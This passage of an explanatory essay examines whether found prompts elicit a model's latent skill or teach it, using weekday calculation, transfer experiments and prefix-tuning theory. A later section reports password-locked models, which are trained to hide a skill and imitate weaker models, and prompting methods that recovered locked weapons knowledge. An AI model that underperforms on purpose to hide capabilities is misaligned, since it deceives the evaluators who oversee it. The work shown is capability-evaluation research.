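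Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results, in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*. They ran GEPA with a cheap model answering the search problems and a strong model writing the prompts, then used the resulting prompts on more expensive models. In 36 of 48 cases, these prompts did at least as well as prompts from a full search on the more expensive model.

When a prompt works on two models, both may have the skill. "Let's think step by step" also raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%. The phrase supplies no arithmetic, so PaLM must have been able to do the arithmetic too. This result is evidence about PaLM, while the evidence about text-davinci-002 comes from that model's own scores.

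The prompt may instead contain the method, and then it should work on any model that can follow it. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts found on three other vision models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on Qwen3.5-4B than a prompt that TextGrad had tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself. The paper takes this as a sign that the prompts contain reusable strategies for the task. If so, transfer to a new model is evidence of what the prompts contain. A prompt that favours a common answer could also transfer, since most models can follow an instruction to answer Sunday when in doubt.

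If the prompt fails on another model, the result is just as ambiguous. The second model may lack the skill, or have it but respond badly to the wording. Neither possibility is evidence that the first model lacks the skill, since its gain on held-out problems is unchanged.

Transfer between models therefore seems to depend more on the prompt than on the first model's skill. An experiment by Oved and colleagues makes it possible to test this. On a task about following precise instructions, they varied which model answered the search problems and which wrote the prompts, then scored all the found prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5:

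| Model answering search problems | Model writing prompts | Score on Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.0% |

When GPT-4.1 nano answered the search problems, prompts written by Sonnet scored 15.1 points higher on Haiku than prompts written by Haiku, but they were no better on nano. A tester who judged nano's skill by how well the prompts worked on Haiku would have reached different conclusions depending on which model wrote them. With Sonnet as the writer, changing the model that answered the search problems made a difference of only 1.4 points.

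The result fits the conclusion, but it comes from one task with three runs per row. With Haiku as the writer, changing the answering model made a 7.6-point difference, although those runs varied widely. Oved and colleagues warn that a search makes no progress if the answering model scores close to zero, because no prompt then looks better than another.

Oved and colleagues suggest that a cheap model's mistakes lead the writer to give explicit instructions, which a stronger model can easily use. Their transferable prompts were longer and contained more directives than the prompts from full searches. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and that the strong writer may have been responsible.

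A second model can provide indirect evidence about the first if the tester knows what the second model can do. Suppose it scores about 15% on weekdays under every ordinary prompt, but 70% when the tester gives it a handwritten calendar recipe. It can follow a method but doesn't produce one unaided. If the found prompt raises its score to 60%, the prompt probably supplies a method, and the first model's gain is weaker evidence of a latent skill. If its score stays at 15%, the prompt probably contains no recipe that such a model can follow, so it is more likely that the first model supplied the method itself. This test only requires running the found prompt and the handwritten recipe on the same dates, whereas the earlier control with a weaker model requires a new search.

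## Telling a skill the prompt elicits from one it teaches

A found prompt can pass every test described so far and still contain a complete explanation of how to work out a weekday. As the first section noted, a correct method works on every date, so no way of dividing the dates can detect such an explanation. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) makes success on new problems a condition for saying that the examples in a prompt have elicited reasoning. This is a sensible minimum, but a prompt that teaches the method also meets it.

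A prompt elicits a skill when the model supplies the method, and teaches it when the prompt does. Two prompts might both raise the held-out score from 41% to 68% (again with invented numbers), one by adding "Work through it carefully" to the request and the other by adding the calendar recipe from the first section, with every month and century code. The first addition contains nothing about calendars, so the model must have supplied a method, and the prompt elicited the skill. The second prompt taught the skill, because the recipe supplied the method.

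### Between a nudge and a recipe

Many prompts partly elicit a skill and partly teach it. "Use Zeller's congruence" names a formula for finding the day of the week but doesn't state it, so the model has to remember it. A longer prompt might say to add up numbers for the year, month, day and century and divide by seven, but leave the model to supply the number for each month. Each extra detail leaves the model less to supply, with no obvious point at which eliciting becomes teaching.

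Even with the full recipe, the model has to carry out the steps in order, keep a running total and treat January and February differently in leap years. Following a written method is itself a skill, and success with the recipe is good evidence of it, but reporting that success as knowledge of the calendar would be a mistake. A claim such as "the model can recall and apply Zeller's congruence when asked to" avoids this mistake by stating what the model contributed.

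Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, treat the same problem for training, where it is also unclear whether new examples elicit a skill or teach it. They measure how much a model learns from n training examples:

excess description length = total loss on the n answers, each measured before the model trains on it − n × the final model's average loss on new problems

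A pure guess among seven weekdays has a loss of about 2.8 bits, and a confident right answer has a loss of almost zero. Suppose a model trains on 100 dates and eventually gets every new date right. If it guessed only on the first two, the excess is about 5.6 bits. If it guessed on 60 before it learned the calendar, the excess is about 168 bits. If the answers are random, the model never improves, so both terms are about 281 bits and the excess is zero.

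A small excess with a large improvement suggests that the model already had the skill and only needed to know which rule to apply. For instance, the single example "14/7/1789: Tuesday" shows that the day comes before the month and that the date is Gregorian, since 14 July 1789 was a Saturday in the Julian calendar. That tells a model familiar with both calendars which one to use, but is of little help if it knows neither.

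Experiments on training support this picture. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often elicit a large share of a model's best performance when the model already has the capability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully trained one. These results concern changes to a model's weights. For prompts, the rough counterpart is length, since a few ordinary words can select a method but can't spell out a code for each of the twelve months.

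### Changing the text to see what the model supplies

A tester can investigate where the method came from by changing the prompt while keeping the dates the same. Unlike the shuffled-answer control, this doesn't require a new search. The invented scores below are for two models that both get 41% of the held-out dates right under the seed prompt. One has learned a method but uses it only when prompted, while the other has only memorised some dates.

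| Added to the seed prompt | Model that knows a method | Model that lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 41% |
| "Work through it carefully" | 68% | 42% |
| Full recipe | 70% | 68% |
| Recipe without its codes | 69% | 44% |
| Recipe with every century code one too high | 5% or 68% | 5% |

The full recipe hardly distinguishes the two models, but the shorter prompts do. If the search returned the recipe, the tester can therefore shorten it one sentence at a time until the gain disappears, scoring each version on the selection set and keeping a deletion if the score stays about the same. Small losses can go unnoticed on 100 dates and add up, so the shortest successful version needs a final score on held-out dates. If the gain survives when only the encouragement is left, the model had its own method and didn't need the recipe. If the gain disappears when the month codes are deleted, the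 model probably depended on them.

The shortest version a tester finds may not be the shortest that would work. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a length limit achieves a given loss, even for a single question and answer, so nobody knows an efficient procedure that works in every case. Failing to shorten the recipe is therefore weak evidence that the model needs all of it.

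A quicker test removes the whole method at once and keeps the encouragement. This resembles making a stripped prompt, except that the tester deletes rules instead of answers. A high score is good evidence of a latent skill. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may know a method and still need a cue to use it. Adding "Use Zeller's congruence" gives a cue but no codes, so it helps show whether the model lacks a method or only needs a cue, provided the model is likely to know that formula.

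The tester can also replace the method with a wrong one. Raising the recipe's century codes by one changes the sum for 14 July 1789 from 135 to 136, and the answer from Tuesday to Wednesday. A model that follows the altered recipe correctly will be a day late on every date, so the tester should count both the correct answers and those exactly one day late. If most are a day late, the model is using the altered recipe. But that doesn't show that the model lacks its own method, because a model that can already work out weekdays may still follow the recipe it is given. This is why the table gives two possible scores for the model that already has a method.

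Finally, the tester can give the original text to another model that lacks the skill. A large gain in that model's performance suggests that the text supplies the method.

### Worked examples with wrong answers

Researchers have often tested prompts whose solved examples contain wrong information. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) usually gave a model 16 examples and replaced their answers with random choices from the possible answers. They tested six language models on up to 26 datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment or choosing the right ending for a sentence. Scores fell by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In a smaller experiment, they made every answer wrong. Two models kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of the examples in three of four comparisons, and in the fourth the score fell by nearly ten points.

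The examples must therefore have helped in some other way. Replacing their texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the answer directly. Examples that didn't pair a text with an answer did little better than no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned during training how texts relate to answers, and that the examples mainly showed which texts, answers and layout to expect. On this reading, the examples elicited that skill rather than teaching it.

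The averages hid large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and found that accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of answers made wrong. On a hate-speech dataset the figure was about 0.8, and the difference between all-correct and all-wrong examples was as large as 80 points. The paper also defines a ratio for how much of the benefit depends on correct answers:

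(score with correct answers − score with random answers) / (score with correct answers − score with no examples)

If solved dates raise the weekday score from 41% to 68%, and the same dates with random weekdays raise it to 60%, the ratio is 8/27, or about 30%. The tester should check that the denominator, the gain from correct answers, is well above zero. In the paper, wrong answers made little difference mostly on tasks the models could barely do, so the correct answers may not have been helping either.

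Recent models seem to use the answers in examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 69.5% to 79.3% with eight correct examples per prompt, and reversed labels lowered its accuracy. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B on five tasks about peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. All three models performed worse on every task when the examples had flipped labels than when there were no examples.

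A large drop still doesn't mean that the correct examples taught the model much. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) points out that a wrong label removes correct evidence and adds evidence for a wrong answer. In its experiments, deleting examples lowered performance by 13.1 points less than relabelling them did. A tester should therefore include a run without the examples. If the model scores 68% with correct weekdays, 64% with no examples and 30% with wrong weekdays, the correct examples added only four points.

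The model's size also affects the result. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared the influence of the examples with that of the label words' ordinary meaning. With flipped labels, the two had about equal influence in the smallest of four models, but the examples had clearly more in the largest, which had 8 billion parameters. A small model may ignore wrong answers because it can't follow examples that contradict what it learned in training. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very badly when "yes" and "no" swapped meanings in a navigation task, while training worked much better. A large model may follow wrong answers even though it knows the right ones, so the change in score doesn't settle whether a model of either size has the skill.

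### What a prompt can add to a fixed network

There may also be limits on what any prompt can teach. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors before the input at every layer of a model. Such a prefix can do anything that words in the same position can do, so its limits also apply to ordinary prompts placed before the question.

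The main limit comes from attention. Suppose that, in one layer, a token gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two words in the question. A prefix that takes a fifth of the attention reduces them to 0.48 and 0.32, but the ratio stays at three to two. For a prefix of one vector that takes a share a of the attention, the layer's output becomes

new output = a × a fixed vector from the prefix + (1 − a) × old output

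The prefix can push a layer's output in a fixed direction, but it can't change how that layer divides its attention among the words in the question. Later layers receive the changed output, so the prefix can affect their attention, though less freely than retraining can.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers whose skills they knew, because they had trained them from scratch on lists of numbers:

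| Tasks in training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort up, sort down, add one, add two | Each of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four | Sort up, then add one | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each number by how often it occurs | 1% |

Without a prefix, the model trained on four tasks scored only 22% to 25% on each, since nothing in the input showed which one to do. The prefix selected the right task and could also combine two skills into a task the model had never seen, but it couldn't teach the model to count repeats. In a smaller model, a method that changes the weights reached 92% on counting repeats, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable parameters scored 0%, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the failure.

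The 93% result helps explain why eliciting and teaching are hard to separate. A calendar recipe similarly gets the model to combine addition and division, which it can already do. Petrov and colleagues would call this combining existing skills, but the recipe also teaches the model how to find a weekday.

The theory doesn't completely rule out teaching by prompt. In a 2023 workshop version, Petrov and colleagues wrote that these methods "cannot learn tasks requiring new attention patterns", which they later softened to "may not be able to". They also acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes do change attention significantly in large language models, and that longer prefixes change it more. This is compatible with the formula, since a prefix can draw attention away from the whole question and alter later layers. But the prefixes still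 performed badly, so the paper doubts that the limit on attention is the cause of their poor performance.

Some networks can compute almost anything with the right prefix. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a proof that a prefix can make a suitable transformer approximate any continuous function, even with a single attention head. That result requires special weights, but Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that random ones are enough. Each learned vector in their prompt stores one input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ. For a new input x, the attention layer approximates a weighted average of the stored answers:

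estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

The number h sets how fast an example's influence fades with distance. The network is untrained, yet with enough stored examples the estimate is accurate on inputs that are not in the prompt. A held-out test would show excellent transfer, even though the skill would come entirely from the prompt.

This proves that transfer alone can't establish a latent skill, but it doesn't describe how prompts usually work. The proof requires a prompt made of learned vectors instead of words, and a function that changes gradually. The weekday changes every day, so averaging the answers for nearby dates would be useless unless the prompt stored nearly every answer.

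*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt to a trained model as evidence about which kind of training data the model is facing. It derives conditions under which the best possible prompt is enough for a task, and argues that other tasks require changing the weights. This supports presuming that a short, general prompt selects a skill the model already has. The support is weaker for a prompt that describes a method, because models also learn in training to follow instructions and could be applying the method they were given.

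### Models with skills that researchers have hidden

To find out how often an elicitation test is wrong, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In programming, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password.

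Greenblatt and colleagues used further training, not prompts, to recover the hidden performance. In programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, it took a few hundred examples. They suggest that a full solution is more informative than a single-letter answer and harder to memorise.

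The recovered skill also carried over to other kinds of problem. After training on 512 solutions from one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, the models did as well on the other areas or levels as they did after training on a mixture. Training on programming unlocked mathematics, and vice versa. Results on MMLU varied by subject. Transfer was about as strong when each area had its own password, so the training hadn't just removed a single shared lock.

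In two of the four main tasks, training on the weaker model's poor answers slightly raised the locked model's accuracy. Those answers could hardly have taught it the skill, so training must have partly restored the model's access to a skill it already had. Similarly, a found prompt that raises a score without containing any useful information about the task is evidence for a latent skill.

Hidden skills in ordinary models may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to perform well with the password, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. The researchers also consider their models poorly suited to testing prompts, because they made no special effort to block clever prompts.

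Other researchers have since tried prompts on models of this kind, including some with a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce unwanted output. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden skill even with the tougher lock. The successful techniques included adding solved examples and writing the beginning of the model's answer. On programming problems with the tougher lock, only further training worked. A tester who relied on prompts would have found nothing that transferred and might have concluded that the model couldn't program. That would have been a false negative, because the researchers had put the skill there themselves.

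Measuring how often the transfer test gives a false positive requires models known to lack the skill, so locked models can't be used, because they all have it. In Petrov and colleagues' small transformers, prefixes scored at least 90% on every skill the model had and at most 1% on two it lacked. A prefix also scored 93% on sorting and adding one, a combined task whose parts the model could already do. Whether that is a false positive depends on whether having both parts of a skill counts as having the skill.

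The toy task used by Greenblatt and colleagues could provide a larger test. Models apply a sequence of named functions to a short list of numbers, and password-locked models skip 16 of the 32 functions unless the password is present. A researcher could also train models that never learn those 16 functions, then run the same prompt search on both kinds. The rate of transfer in the models that never learned the functions would be the test's false positive rate, and the rate of failure in the locked models would be its false negative rate. The prompts would have to be learned vectors or solved examples, since such small models can't process English instructions.

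### What counts as having the skill

Some disagreements about a transfer result are about what it means to have a capability. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, described in the first section, a model has an ability if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it is, in effect, trying. Greenblatt and colleagues' informal definition is that a model has a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

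Safety evaluators often ask instead what a specified amount of prompting or training can bring out. METR's guidelines, for example, let testers improve the prompts, tools and training on separate tasks before the final test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two common approaches: prompting a version of the model trained only to be helpful, and training the model on the particular dangerous task.

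These definitions can give different verdicts on the same weekday results:

| Result on new dates | Succeeds when it tries | Some reasonable prompt works | A stated effort brings it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% with "Work through it carefully" | Has the skill | Has the skill | Has the skill |
| 68% only with the full recipe | Depends on whether the conditions can include a recipe | Not shown | Has the skill, if the effort includes writing a recipe |
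| 41% with every prompt, 68% after training on ten dates | Shown only for the trained model | Not shown | Has the skill, if the effort includes training |

A higher score wouldn't settle the disagreement about whether to include the recipe. Someone who wants to know whether the model understands the calendar should exclude it, as Greenblatt and colleagues' definition does, while an evaluator worried about misuse has reason to include it.

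The training result is harder to classify. Ten dates are very few to learn the calendar from, so success after training on them suggests that the original model already had most of the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition excludes skills that only training can bring out, but they use training in their experiments to detect skills that a password would also reveal. Success after training can therefore be evidence that a suitable prompt exists, even when nobody has found one.

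The line between prompting and training is not fixed either. Redwood Research counts adjusting a prompt made of learned vectors as training, even though the model's weights do not change. Under a definition based on effort, searching for such vectors would therefore support a different claim from searching for words, even if both prompts scored 68% on the same dates.
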